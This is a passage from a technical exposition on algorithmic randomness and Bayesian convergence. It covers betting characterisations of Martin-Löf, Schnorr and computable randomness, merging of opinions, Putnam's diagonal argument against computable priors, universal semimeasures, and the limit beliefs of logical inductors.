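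They then build a world from infinitely many separate blocks of bits, where each block satisfies such a system and the bits are otherwise random. A block with r equations takes its positions from a pool of r⁸. A program can compute a list of r²⁴ candidate blocks, each with r² positions from the pool and its own equations. The chosen block is identified by its number in the list, which takes only 240 bits when r is 1,024. The rest of the description grows no faster than the logarithm of r, so a large enough r satisfies the condition for the test.

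At stage k, the candidates have to defeat the first k bettors. Given fair bits, each of these bettors is likely either to read the whole pool or to leave a fixed fraction of it unread. If it leaves a fraction unread, then for most candidates the bits it has already read never determine the next bit it reads, so every bet it makes is fair.

A bettor that reads the whole pool will reach bits that the equations determine, but it profits only if it stakes a noticeable amount on them. Liu and Meng show that any bettor can scale down its bets so that the squares of the fractions it stakes add up to at most 1/2, and still win wherever it won before. Over a pool of r⁸ positions, the fractions then add up to at most r⁴/√2. Each position belongs to at most 2/r⁶ of the candidates, so the total fraction the bettor stakes inside the block, averaged over the candidates, is at most √2/r², or about a millionth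 for r = 1,024.

They can therefore choose a candidate that works against all k bettors at once. Any one bettor stakes a finite total on determined bits with probability 1, and its scaled bets on fair bits gain only a bounded amount. Almost every world built this way is Kolmogorov–Loveland random, and all of them fail the test.

Petrović (2026) considers computable rules that select positions in increasing order and never reach the same position from two different histories. Any such rule selects a Martin-Löf random sequence from a Kolmogorov–Loveland random one. If the original sequence is not itself Martin-Löf random, this flaw can therefore be hard to find by examining parts of the sequence.

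### A universal bettor

The class of lower semicomputable bettors has a single strongest member. Muchnik (2008) states this in *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* for supermartingales, which describe bettors who may also throw money away. Their capital today must be at least the average of its two possible values tomorrow.

We can build the universal bettor by running all programs in parallel and treating each program's output as rising estimates of a supermartingale with starting capital at most 1. If a program's next estimates would violate these conditions, we keep its last valid ones. This lists every lower semicomputable supermartingale with starting capital at most 1. Summing them, with weight 2⁻ⁱ on the ith, gives another lower semicomputable supermartingale, whose capital is always at least 2⁻ⁱ times that of the ith bettor. At fair-coin prices, multiplying its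 capital after a finite sequence of outcomes s by the probability of s gives a universal semimeasure of the kind Solomonoff used for prediction.

The class of total computable martingales has no universal member. Franklin and Porter explain that no program can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, so the same construction cannot begin. Svozil's two theorems on computable traders and price paths also rule out constructing a universal computable bettor another way. For any candidate with exact capital, there is a computable world where it never gains and another computable bettor wins on every bit.

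This argument fails for the universal lower semicomputable bettor. There is still a path on which the bettor never gains, and the world it produces is Martin-Löf random. But no program can compute that path, because a program that can only approximate two amounts from below cannot determine which is smaller.

A reasoner that updates its prior is safe from all lower semicomputable bettors if it is safe from the universal one. It fails in exactly the worlds where the universal bettor wins, and these worlds form the largest null set that a Martin-Löf test can cover. A weighted sum of all total computable bettors also wins wherever any of them does, but forming it requires knowing which programs always halt, so the sum is not itself a total computable bettor.

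### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr proved that Martin-Löf tests and lower semicomputable martingales define the same random worlds, but did not accept these martingales as betting strategies. To place a bet, a bettor needs to know what the capital will be after a 0 and after a 1. For a lower semicomputable martingale, both estimates can keep rising, so the estimate for 0 may be higher after an hour of computing and the estimate for 1 higher after a year. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Schnorr saw no evident reason to approximate capital from below but not from above.

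Kjos-Hanssen, Nies and Stephan (2014), in *Lowness for the class of Schnorr random reals*, describe Schnorr's position as a middle way between Church's notion of randomness, which he considered too weak, and Martin-Löf's, which he considered too strong. He wanted a definition based on computable betting, and this led to computable randomness and Schnorr randomness.

Muchnik found another way in which lower semicomputable bettors do not behave like players. A computable bettor can divide its bets, as above, between one bettor for the even-numbered bits and one for the odd-numbered bits. Muchnik proved that this division can fail for lower semicomputable supermartingales. Some world fails a Martin-Löf test even though no such supermartingale wins there by betting only on even-numbered bits or only on odd-numbered bits. Muchnik compares this to a tournament where two referees take turns tossing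 a coin, and the whole record of tosses can be flawed even though no such bettor can fault either referee's tosses. Dividing the bets requires knowing the fraction that the bettor stakes at each step, which approximations from below do not provide.

Some researchers hoped that the Kolmogorov–Loveland bettors would answer the objection. *Computable randomness and betting for computable probability spaces* (2012) explains that if these bettors caught everything a Martin-Löf test catches, Martin-Löf randomness could be defined in terms of computable bettors. Liu and Meng's theorem shows that they miss some of what a Martin-Löf test catches.

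Another reply uses the computable martingale processes of John Hitchcock and Jack Lutz, which win on exactly the sequences that fail a Martin-Löf test. Their fairness condition is weaker than that of a martingale, which must be fair after every string. A martingale process only has to be fair on average over all strings of the same length on which its capital has had the same history. For example, suppose a process has £1 after a first bit of either 0 or 1. It may then have £2 after 00 and 01 and nothing after 10 and 11. If the first bit is 0, its money doubles whatever the second bit is. Buss and Minnes, in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Randomness*, object that these processes do not correspond to any reasonable betting algorithm.

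Buss and Minnes propose bettors that toss coins, using strategies anyone with a computer and a coin could follow. At each step, the bettor computes a probability p and a stake q between 0 and 2. With probability p it bets on the next bit, which multiplies its capital by q if the bit is 0 and by 2 − q if it is 1. Otherwise the bit stays hidden and the bettor computes a new p and q.

What these bettors detect depends on how they have to win:

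- If the expected capital after n bets must tend to infinity as n grows, the random worlds are exactly the Martin-Löf random ones.
- If the capital must tend to infinity with probability 1, they are the partial computably random ones.
- If the bettor must also be certain never to wait forever, whichever world it is in, they are the computably random ones. This holds whether it has to win in expectation or with probability 1.

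Waiting connects the first case to lower semicomputable bettors. A run that never makes n bets counts as having zero capital after n bets. The expected capital after a given string is therefore an infinite sum, with one term for each sequence of bets and waits that could have led there. A program can approximate this sum from below by computing more and more terms, but it may not be able to determine how many runs will still bet.

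Buss and Minnes say that their result partially addresses Schnorr's critique. It provides strategies that someone could carry out, but only by changing the definition of winning. In a world that is partial computably random but not Martin-Löf random, some strategy's expected capital tends to infinity, but no strategy's actual capital does so with probability 1. A reasoner in that world faces an opponent whose average winnings are unlimited, but no opponent who plays once is certain to win an unlimited amount from the reasoner.

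### Bettors with a halting oracle

A stronger class of bettors can consult an oracle for the halting problem. Worlds that are Martin-Löf random even relative to this oracle are called 2-random. For example, the binary digits of Chaitin's halting probability Ω form a sequence that is Martin-Löf random but not 2-random, because a bettor with the oracle can compute each digit and double its capital every time.

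In terms of compression, a sequence is 2-random if and only if, for some constant c, there are infinitely many n for which no program of n − c bits or fewer prints its first n bits. Martin-Löf had already found that no infinite sequence meets this condition for every n. Nies and colleagues proved both directions of the equivalence, and Miller, in *Every 2-random real is Kolmogorov random*, independently proved that every 2-random sequence meets the condition for infinitely many n.

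The hierarchy continues with oracles for the halting problems of machines that themselves have oracles. If a formula of arithmetic defines a world bit by bit, the formula determines how many levels of oracle a program needs to compute that world. A bettor with those oracles can exploit fair-coin prices in that world, even if the world is random relative to every class in the table.

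## What a reasoner learns in worlds that pass the computable tests

A reasoner that keeps misjudging something gives bettors a way to profit. So if no bettor in a given class wins an unlimited amount against it, its probabilities must converge, and for many questions they converge to the truth. The class of bettors determines which questions these are. From here on, P can again be any computable prior, not just the fair-coin measure.

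### The convergence theorems of Lévy and Doob

Suppose P is the fair-coin prior, and divide the bits into blocks of length 3, 4, 5 and so on. Let U be the event that some block consists entirely of ones. At the start, U has probability of about 23 percent. If a block of ones appears, P(U|s) rises to 1 and stays there. If none appears, we expect P(U|s) to fall toward 0, because longer blocks are less likely to be all ones.

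Paul Lévy proved in the 1930s that, with probability 1, the reasoner's probability for any given event tends to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem also covers any function f that assigns a number to each world and has a finite average. The reasoner's estimate of f after a string s is the average of f over the worlds that begin with s, weighted by P, and these estimates converge to the actual value of f with probability 1. Joseph Doob proved a similar result for bettors, that the capital of a martingale converges to a finite value with probability 1.

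There are exceptions, such as the world 110 1110 11110 …, where each block is a run of ones followed by a zero. P(U|s) starts at 0.23, rises to 0.56 just before the first block ends, and falls to 0.12 after it. It then rises to 0.53 just before the second block ends and falls to 0.06 after it. U is false in this world, but its probability keeps rising above 1/2.

A bettor can profit from this by spending all its capital on tickets on U whenever they cost less than 1/4 and selling them when they cost 1/2 or more. It then at least doubles its money with every block. It can reproduce these tickets by betting on one bit at a time, as in the proof of Ville's theorem.

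An upcrossing is a rise in price from below a to at least b. The bettor multiplies its capital by at least (b/a)ᵏ over k upcrossings, so by Ville's inequality the probability of k upcrossings is at most (a/b)ᵏ. Infinitely many upcrossings therefore have probability zero. If prices fail to converge, they must make infinitely many upcrossings for some pair of fractions a < b. There are countably many such pairs, so failure to converge also has probability zero. Doob's theorem follows in the same way if the bettor trades shares in another bettor's capital.

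A program can carry out these trades if it can compute the prices. It needs a small margin because it may never be able to determine whether a price is exactly a. In a computably random world, every computable bettor's capital therefore converges to a finite value. The converse also holds, because convergent capital is bounded.

### Events whose probability a program can compute

The upcrossing bettor forces prices to converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Another bettor can force them to converge to the truth for a large class of events. Call an event listable if a program can list strings such that the event is true exactly when one of them appears. Let U be any listable event whose probability P(U) a program can compute.

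For each k, the program lists strings until the rest of U, which we call Rₖ, has probability below 4⁻ᵏ. Let nₖ be the length of the longest string listed by then; we can choose the nₖ to increase. The bettor buys 2ᵏ tickets on Rₖ for every k = 1, 2, 3, …, at a total cost of less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

In a world where U is false, the first nₖ bits rule out every string on the list so far, so from then on U and Rₖ have the same probability. If that probability does not tend to 0, then for some c > 0 it is at least c infinitely often. Each time this happens after bit nₖ, the tickets on Rₖ alone are worth at least 2ᵏc. The bettor's capital is therefore unbounded, and because a program can compute the nₖ, the capital exceeds a schedule infinitely often. So U's probability tends to 0 in every Schnorr random world where U is false. In worlds where U is true, its probability reaches 1 after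 finitely many bits.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, prove that this kind of learning succeeds in exactly the Schnorr random worlds. They consider non-negative quantities f that a program reading the world can approximate from below. If a program can also compute the average of f, the reasoner's estimates converge to the actual value of f in every Schnorr random world.

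In all other worlds, the estimates of some such quantity fail to converge. Suppose a world fails a Schnorr test G₁, G₂, …, and let f be the number of these sets that contain a given world. The average of f is at most 1, but f is infinite in the world that fails the test. For any number b, once the reasoner has seen enough bits of that world, f exceeds b in every world that begins with them, so the reasoner's estimate of f exceeds b too. The estimates therefore grow without bound.

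The bettor for U also provides a rate of convergence. In a Schnorr random world, the bettor's capital eventually stays below the schedule that equals k from bit nₖ until bit nₖ₊₁. If U is false in that world, the probability of U is therefore below k/2ᵏ from bit nₖ on, for every large enough k. A program can compute nₖ, so this rate is computable.

This derivation settles a case that Huttegger and colleagues left open. They proved that a program with access to the whole world can compute a rate for any quantity in their theorem. They obtained a rate that is computable without such access only for worlds where every function a program can compute from the world is bounded by some computable function. These worlds have probability zero under the fair-coin prior. For other worlds, they named listable events with computable probability as the simplest case they had not settled.

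Even with a computable rate, the reasoner cannot tell when it has converged, because how large k must be depends on the world. But it can compute how long to wait and how confident to be that the wait is long enough. By Ville's inequality, the chance that P(Rₖ|s) ever reaches ε is at most 4⁻ᵏ/ε. In the block example, the blocks of up to 10 bits end after 52 bits, and the chance that any later block is all ones is below 1/1,024. The reasoner can therefore be 99 percent sure that after 52 bits its probability for U will never again be wrong by 0.1 or more.

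### Events that a program can only confirm

Some listable events have a probability that a program can approximate only from below. For these events, a reasoner may fail to converge even if it is safe from every lower semicomputable bettor.

Chaitin's halting probability Ω provides an example. Let V be the event that the world, read as a binary fraction, is less than Ω. V is listable because a program can approach Ω from below and list strings that guarantee a fraction below Ω. Suppose the world consists of the binary digits of Ω itself, so V is false. Under the fair-coin prior, the probability of V after n bits is the binary fraction formed by the remaining digits of Ω. This probability is at least 3/4 whenever the next two digits are 11 and at most 1/4 whenever they are 00. Both pairs occur infinitely often because the sequence is Martin-Löf random.

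The upcrossing bettor would triple its money on each upcrossing if it could read the prices. But a program can only estimate them from below, so it can confirm that V's price is high enough to sell, but never that it is low enough to buy. No other lower semicomputable bettor wins in this world either.

The worlds without this defect, called density random, are the Martin-Löf random worlds in which the probability of every listable event tends to the truth. For any fixed computable number p above 1, Huttegger and colleagues prove that these are exactly the worlds where the reasoner's estimates converge for every quantity f that a program can approximate from below and for which fᵖ has a finite average. Other researchers had already proved the result for fair coins, including the case p = 1. A bettor with a halting oracle can compute the probability of any listable event, so the previous subsection's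 argument applies to it. Safety from such bettors is therefore enough for convergence on all listable events.

A computable rate is no longer possible for all these events. Huttegger and colleagues show that under the fair-coin prior, every density random world has some listable event whose probability converges more slowly than any program can predict. For each k, they construct a listable event Uₖ as follows:

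1. Number all programs, and run them in parallel to find those that halt when given their own number as input.
2. When program e halts, reserve e + k + 1 consecutive positions. They start later than the number e has printed, and later than any earlier starting point.
3. Let Uₖ be the event that, for some program, all its reserved positions contain zeros.

The probability of Uₖ is below 2⁻ᵏ, so a Martin-Löf random world lies outside Uₖ for some k. If the world is also density random, the probability of that Uₖ, given the bits seen so far, tends to 0 as the reasoner sees more bits. Suppose a program e could compute the rate by printing, for each input i, a number of bits after which this probability stays below 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ᵏ⁺¹⁾. On input e it halts, and its reserved positions start after the number of bits it printed. Just before they start, the chance that they will all contain zeros is still 2⁻⁽ᵉ⁺ᵏ⁺¹⁾.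 The probability of Uₖ is then at least that high, which contradicts the program's output, so no program can compute the rate.

An intermediate class of quantities, between those covered by the two theorems, contains those that a program can approximate quickly from below, though it may not be able to compute how quickly. The average error after t steps, suitably measured, must shrink so fast that multiplying it by any power of t and summing over all t still gives a finite total. Huttegger and colleagues call a world maximal Doob random if the reasoner's estimates of all these quantities converge there. Every Martin-Löf random world is maximal Doob random, so safety from lower semicomputable bettors is enough to make these estimates converge. Every maximal Doob random world is also Schnorr random. Huttegger and colleagues suspect that some Schnorr random worlds are not maximal Doob random,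 but they have no proof.

### What two reasoners must agree on

Merging of opinions concerns two reasoners who see the same bits. A prior Q merges with P if, with P-probability 1, the largest difference between their updated probabilities across all events tends to zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Q merges with P if every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later showed that this condition is also necessary.

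For example, let Q give weight 1/4 to the fair-coin prior and 3/4 to the prior of a coin that lands 0 a third of the time. Q merges with the fair-coin prior, but the two coins' priors do not merge with each other. A reasoner with the fair-coin prior is certain that the long-run share of zeros is a half, and a reasoner with the other prior is certain that it is a third. No finite string changes either view, so their largest disagreement stays at 1.

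Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, asks how far computable reasoners must agree about randomness for their opinions to merge. If every world that is random for one reasoner, P, is also random for another, Q, then Q merges with P. This holds whether "random" means Schnorr, computably, Martin-Löf or density random.

The proof again uses a bettor. Suppose some event has probability greater than q > 0 under P but probability zero under Q. For each n, a program can find a finite list of strings with total probability above q under P and below 2⁻ⁿ under Q. As in the proof of Ville's theorem, a bettor facing Q's prices can buy a ticket on each list and win without limit in every world that fits infinitely many of them. Together, those worlds have probability at least q under P, so some of them are random for P but not for Q. If two priors agree about which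 worlds are random, there can be no such event, so they meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition.

Although computable randomness is weaker than Martin-Löf randomness, agreement about computable randomness is the stronger condition. Zaffora Blando reports that it implies agreement about Martin-Löf randomness, and proves that agreement about Martin-Löf randomness implies agreement about density randomness. Agreement about Kurtz randomness does not guarantee that two computable priors merge, and it is open whether it guarantees even that they come to agree about events a fixed number of bits ahead.

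Agreement about any of the four notions is a stronger condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, so these results do not enlarge the set of priors that merge. They do show what the condition means for computable reasoners. The worlds that are random for a prior obey the statistical laws the prior implies, such as the long-run share of ones, so reasoners who agree about randomness expect the same laws to hold.

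For predictions of the next bit, the connection with randomness is exact. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, measure disagreement about the next bit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(s) = P(0|s) ln [P(0|s)/Q(0|s)] + P(1|s) ln [P(1|s)/Q(1|s)].

The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. If P always predicts 1/2 and Q predicts 1/2 + eₙ for bit n, the divergence is about 2eₙ² when eₙ is small. The sum over all bits is finite when eₙ is of order 1/n but infinite when eₙ is of order 1/√n, even though the predictions still approach each other. An older theorem of Vladimir Vovk implies that no world is Martin-Löf random for both priors when the sum is infinite.

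The new theorem concerns every computable prior Q that gives each string positive probability and whose total divergence has a finite average under P. A world is Martin-Löf random for P if and only if its total divergence is finite for every such Q. If the average must also be computable, the same condition characterizes Schnorr randomness instead.

One direction is easy, because a program can approximate the total divergence from below, and any such quantity with a finite average is finite in every Martin-Löf random world. For the other direction, Huttegger and colleagues take any quantity that a program can approximate from below and show how to build a computable Q whose total divergence from P equals it.

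The result covers only computable priors Q, so it excludes Solomonoff's universal weighting, which is not computable. The predictions of that weighting approach those of any computable P with P-probability 1, but they fail to do so in some Martin-Löf random worlds. According to Huttegger and colleagues, nobody has yet identified the notion of randomness that picks out exactly the worlds where they succeed.

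### Failures to which the reasoner gives probability zero

The phrase "with probability 1" in the classical theorems refers to the reasoner's own prior. A reasoner can therefore be certain that it will find the truth just because it has given all its possible failures probability zero. Gordon Belot makes this objection in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), which calls Bayesian agents "supremely self-confident". Each agent is certain that its forecasts will be calibrated, although its typical outcome is failure.

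"Typical" here has a topological meaning, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding finite strings of any length to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can force the sequence to have it. For example, the second player can repeatedly bring the share of ones down to 10 percent by adding long runs of zeros. A reasoner with a fair-coin prior is therefore badly calibrated in a typical set of worlds, to which its prior assigns probability zero.

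The certainty also depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up. Avoiding finite Dutch books requires additivity only for finitely many events, and some priors that obey only this weaker rule do not give probability 1 to reaching the truth. Others do, but lack a stronger guarantee. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) constructs a prior whose probabilities converge to the truth with probability 1. For any given threshold, its errors eventually stay below that threshold outside a small set of worlds, but no single small set works for every threshold. The paper also refutes a 2021 theorem on when the stronger guarantee holds. Giving up countable additivity can therefore make a reasoner more modest, but it can also reduce what the reasoner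 can expect to learn.

Huttegger and colleagues reply that the set of failures is not arbitrary, because for a broad enough class of effective quantities, estimates fail in exactly the worlds that are not random for the prior. In one of their examples, a reasoner locates a point in a square by repeatedly dividing the square into quarters. The point is a corner of a closed polygon, and from the third stage on, the small square containing it touches the polygon only at that corner. The reasoner therefore gives probability zero to the true claim that the point lies in the polygon. On their account, the reasoner fails here because the corner is not random enough.

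This answers the charge that a Bayesian can hide any failure. A computable reasoner fails on these quantities only in worlds that break some statistical law that follows from its prior and that a program can test. But the reply does not show that such worlds are unlikely in any sense independent of the prior.

Suppose a reasoner with a fair-coin prior sees 3,000 bits, of which a third are ones. It estimates the number of positions in the whole sequence at which the share of ones so far is below 40 percent. Since it expects half of all later bits to be ones, it predicts that the share will climb back above 40 percent after about 2,000 more bits. If a third of the bits continue to be ones, the share never recovers, and the reasoner keeps raising its estimate while still predicting that the share is about to recover. The world is not random for the fair-coin prior, but that offers little reassurance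 because the prior is what is wrong.

Choosing a better computable prior only changes which computable worlds the reasoner fails to learn. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses Putnam's argument that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable hypothesis, and concludes that reasoners converge only if they share assumptions about the world beyond its computability. For example, suppose the next bit is always the one P considers less likely. A reasoner who gave that world positive probability becomes nearly certain of each next bit, while a reasoner who uses P never gives it a probability above 1/2. Zaffora Blando accepts this dependence on shared assumptions, on the grounds that Hume's problem of induction allows only justifications that rest on assumptions.

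The betting version of the theorems avoids part of the objection because it does not exclude any world as improbable. In every world, either the reasoner learns what the theorem guarantees or some bettor wins without limit against the reasoner. The table shows which bettors are needed for each guarantee.

| What the reasoner is guaranteed | Bettors it must be safe from |
|---|---|
| Its probability for every listable event with a computable probability tends to the truth, at a computable rate | Computable bettors who win on a schedule |
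| The capital of every computable bettor facing its prices converges | All computable bettors |
| The total divergence from its next-bit predictions is finite for every computable prior for which the average total is finite | Lower semicomputable bettors |
| Its probability for every listable event tends to the truth | Bettors with a halting oracle are enough; lower semicomputable bettors are not |

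The reasoner itself cannot use a bettor's success as a warning, because it can only update P, and by Ville's theorem P already assigns probability zero to the bettor's winnings growing without bound.

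## Counting gains only in worlds that can be described

A criterion can allow every bettor but count a gain only if it occurs in a world that some program can compute. There are countably many such worlds, so one prior can give each a positive probability. If that prior sets the prices, no bettor can win without limit in any of these worlds, even when the prices are held fixed. Restricting the bettors to polynomial time did not guarantee this for limit beliefs.

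### The bound for a reasoner that updates

At fair prices, a bettor's capital is the average of its two possible next values, weighted by P(0|s) and P(1|s). Neither value can be negative, so if the next bit is b, then P(b|s)·d(sb) ≤ d(s). A single bit therefore multiplies the capital by at most 1/P(b|s). Let sₙ be the first n bits of a world x. The conditional probabilities of these bits multiply to P(sₙ), which gives

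d(sₙ) ≤ d(start)/P(sₙ).

P(sₙ) never falls below P(x), the probability of the single world x. If P(x) is positive, the bettor can never hold more than 1/P(x) times its starting capital. This bound applies to any bettor who bets at fair prices and never goes into debt, including one with an oracle or one who knows x in advance. A bettor who knows x can approach the bound by staking everything on the correct bit each time.

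Suppose a prior gives probability 1/100 to the world of all ones and spreads the remaining 99/100 as a fair coin would. The table compares this prior with the plain fair-coin prior for a bettor who starts with £1, stakes everything on ones each time and always wins.

| Ones so far | Mixed prior's price for another 1 | Capital against the mixed prior | Capital against the fair-coin prior |
|---|---|---|---|
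| 0 | 0.505 | £1 | £1 |
| 5 | 0.62 | £24 | £32 |
| 10 | 0.96 | £91 | £1,024 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | £99.99 | £1,048,576 |

This protection weakens the mixed prior very little. The prior gives every string at least 99 percent of its fair-coin probability, so a bettor who relies on the fair-coin probabilities can gain at most about 1 percent by betting against it.

Giving x positive probability also limits how often the reasoner can be surprised. Whenever it gives the next bit of x a probability of 1/2 or less, P(sₙ) falls by at least half. If P(x) is 1/100, this can happen at most six times in the whole sequence.

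### The same bound at frozen prices

At frozen prices a trader's value need not behave like a martingale, but the bound needs only its average on a single day. Suppose a trader's value Vₙ never falls below −b in any world. Since every trade is at a fair price, the average of Vₙ under P is zero. The world x contributes P(x)·Vₙ(x) to this average, and all the other worlds together contribute at least −b(1 − P(x)). Therefore

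Vₙ(x) ≤ b(1 − P(x))/P(x).

A trader who risks $1 can never be more than $99 ahead in a world of probability 1/100. Diffractor's trader can come as close to this limit as we like but not exceed it, because shares in the initial strings of a world x never cost less than P(x). If P(x) is zero, its peak gains in x have no limit. Coherent frozen prices on a sequence of bits are therefore safe in exactly the worlds to which they give positive probability, whether the criterion admits every trader or only polynomial-time ones.

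The criterion must test whether gains are unbounded within a single world. A bettor who risks $1 can gain at most $99 in a world of probability one in a hundred but up to $999,999 in a world of probability one in a million, so the largest gains across different worlds can still grow without bound. The original logical induction criterion pools gains across worlds, and no frozen prices can pass it. If we judge each world separately, frozen prices that give every computable sequence positive probability keep gains bounded in each of those worlds.

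### Putnam's diagonal argument

No program can compute such prices. Hilary Putnam argued this in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, reconstructs the argument as a conflict between two demands: that a prediction method become confident of any computable pattern that continues long enough, and that a program be able to carry out the method.

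Given a computable prior P, we can write a program that extends a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit whose probability under P is below 0.6. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1, and the program can find it by computing them precisely enough. A rule that always chose the less likely bit could get stuck if the two probabilities were equal. The resulting sequence is computable, but its first n bits have probability below 0.6ⁿ, so P gives the whole sequence probability zero. A bettor running the same program multiplies its capital by more than 5/3 with every bit.

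Giving this sequence some probability produces a new computable prior, which has its own diagonal sequence. But a computable prior can cover a whole collection of sequences if a single program can generate the ith sequence from i, by giving that sequence a probability of 2⁻ⁱ. No program can do this for all computable sequences, but one can for the primitive recursive sequences, whose programs use only loops with a length fixed before they start. A computable prior can therefore meet a criterion that counts gains only in primitive recursive worlds.

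Putnam thought that scientists avoid the conflict by using whichever proposed hypothesis has survived the data so far. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that this only moves the difficulty to the supply of hypotheses, because no program can propose every computable hypothesis and nothing else. A Bayesian with access to the same supply would do just as well. Carnap kept computability and dropped the demand that a method learn every computable pattern. A criterion that counts gains in all computable worlds keeps that demand and gives up computability.

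Svozil's countermarket uses Putnam's construction against a trader. A program reads the trader's position, then lowers the price if the trader holds shares and raises it if the trader has sold borrowed ones. If the trader has no position, the price can move either way. For example, a trader holds one share, then owes one, then has no position. If the price starts at 100 and moves 10 percent each time, it goes to 90, 99 and 108.9, and the trader loses 10, then 9, then nothing.

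This version requires exact positions. If the trader's program only approximates them, the market program may never determine whether a position is exactly zero. Svozil constructs a trader of this kind that makes a profit in at least one period on every computable price path. But for every such trader there is a computable path on which its total gain is never positive.

### The universal semimeasure

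A limit-computable prior can give every computable sequence positive probability. The standard construction starts from a universal semimeasure. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, define a semimeasure as a weighting of strings in which the weights of s0 and s1 add up to at most the weight of s. A lower semicomputable semimeasure M is universal if, for every other lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, there is a constant w > 0 such that

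M(s) ≥ w·ν(s) for every string s.

Up to a constant factor, w can be 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program for ν. If ν puts all its weight on one computable sequence, M gives every initial string of that sequence a weight of at least w. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, this minimum is about one millionth, up to the same factor.

M itself cannot serve as a set of prices. Some programs print s and then nothing more, so the weights of s0 and s1 can add up to less than the weight of s. Suppose the resulting prices for the next bit are 0.50 for a 0 and 0.30 for a 1. A bettor buys both tickets for £0.80 and is certain to collect £1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the semimeasure problem and describes the usual repair, which rescales the two weights at each step:

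P(s1) = P(s)·M(s1)/(M(s0) + M(s1)),

and likewise for P(s0), with P(start) = 1. Rescaling never lowers a conditional probability, so P(s) ≥ M(s), and every computable sequence still has positive probability. A program can approach each P(s) by recalculating the ratios as its estimates of M rise. These prices are therefore limit-computable, and when frozen they are safe from every trader in every computable world.

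Sterkenburg uses Putnam's original argument to explain why M's predictions, unlike its weights, cannot be approximated from below. Suppose a program could do this. We feed M ones until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, which must happen because the all-ones sequence is computable. We then add a 0 and repeat. This produces a computable sequence in which M gives the actual next bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. But M gives every computable sequence positive weight, so this can happen only finitely many times.

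The diagonal argument also applies to limit-computable priors if we give the program that builds the sequence a halting oracle. Every limit-computable prior gives probability zero to some limit-computable sequence, and Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at each higher level of oracles. A prior that covers every world at one level must therefore be harder to compute than those worlds. Only countably many worlds can be defined in the language of arithmetic, so some prior covers them all, but no arithmetical formula can define that prior.

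*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* compares seven classes of measures and semimeasures, checking for each pair whether one class contains an element that dominates every element of the other, as M does. The 49 cases reduce to four basic ones, and domination is possible in two of them.

The guarantee can be extremely weak. If the shortest program for a world has 1,000 bits, the world's weight may be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a trader who risks $1 could gain about $10³⁰¹ without violating the bound. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* notes that on some universal computers, ten zeros followed by endless ones have a shorter program than endless zeros. Changing the computer can change how much a trader may win in a world, but not which worlds are safe.

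### What a logical inductor's limit beliefs cover

The limit beliefs of a logical inductor also give positive probability to every computable sequence of bits that the axioms leave open. This follows from Garrabrant and colleagues' uniform non-dogmatism theorem. If a program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that are jointly consistent with the axioms, then there is a single ε > 0 such that every φₙ has a limiting probability of at least ε.

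The sentences can be ever longer conjunctions of a theory's axioms, so the theorem applies to whole theories. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, for example, has infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner treated them as independent and gave each a probability of 1/2, it would give probability zero to all of them being true. A logical inductor that starts from pure logic gives this a positive limiting probability, provided the theory is consistent.

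The proof uses one trader for each number k. Trader k buys shares in the listed sentences when they cost less than 1/(k + 1), up to a total of k + 1 shares, so it spends at most $1. If the limiting prices had no positive lower bound, each trader would eventually buy all its shares. Trader k would then be at least k dollars ahead in a world where every listed sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues combine these traders into one that exploits the market.

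The proof that the limit beliefs dominate the universal semimeasure M uses a similar trader, which buys shares in strings that are cheap compared with the current estimate of their weight under M. If no constant bounded the ratio of M to the limiting prices, the trader's average payout, weighted by M, could grow without limit. In at least one world, its payout would be at least that average.

M does not dominate the limit beliefs. Some programs halt and print 0, and others halt and print 1. An infinite sequence separates the two kinds if it has a 0 at the number of every program that prints 0 and halts, and a 1 at the number of every program that prints 1 and halts. A program can list these requirements, so by uniform non-dogmatism the limit beliefs give the set of separating sequences positive probability. No separating sequence is computable, and M gives the whole set weight zero.

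To see why, suppose their weight were r > 0. Fix a length at which the initial strings of separating sequences have a total weight of at most 1.2r. A program can raise its estimates for extensions of these strings until it has found a weight of 0.8r, and then choose the next value it needs by weighted majority. If that value were wrong for a program that halts, the extensions with the right value would have a weight of at most 1.2r − 0.4r = 0.8r. But they include all the separating sequences, whose weight is r. The majority value would therefore always be right, and a program could compute a separating sequence, which is impossible.

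For the same reason, M gives weight zero to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that conditioning M on more axioms each day cannot produce reasonable beliefs about arithmetic, because the probability of the accumulated axioms would tend to zero and the conditional probabilities could be badly behaved.

### Whole logical worlds

In arithmetic, every reasoner passes a criterion that counts gains only in computable worlds. A world that stays plausible forever is a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and no program can compute one. No gain would ever count, so even a reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day would pass.

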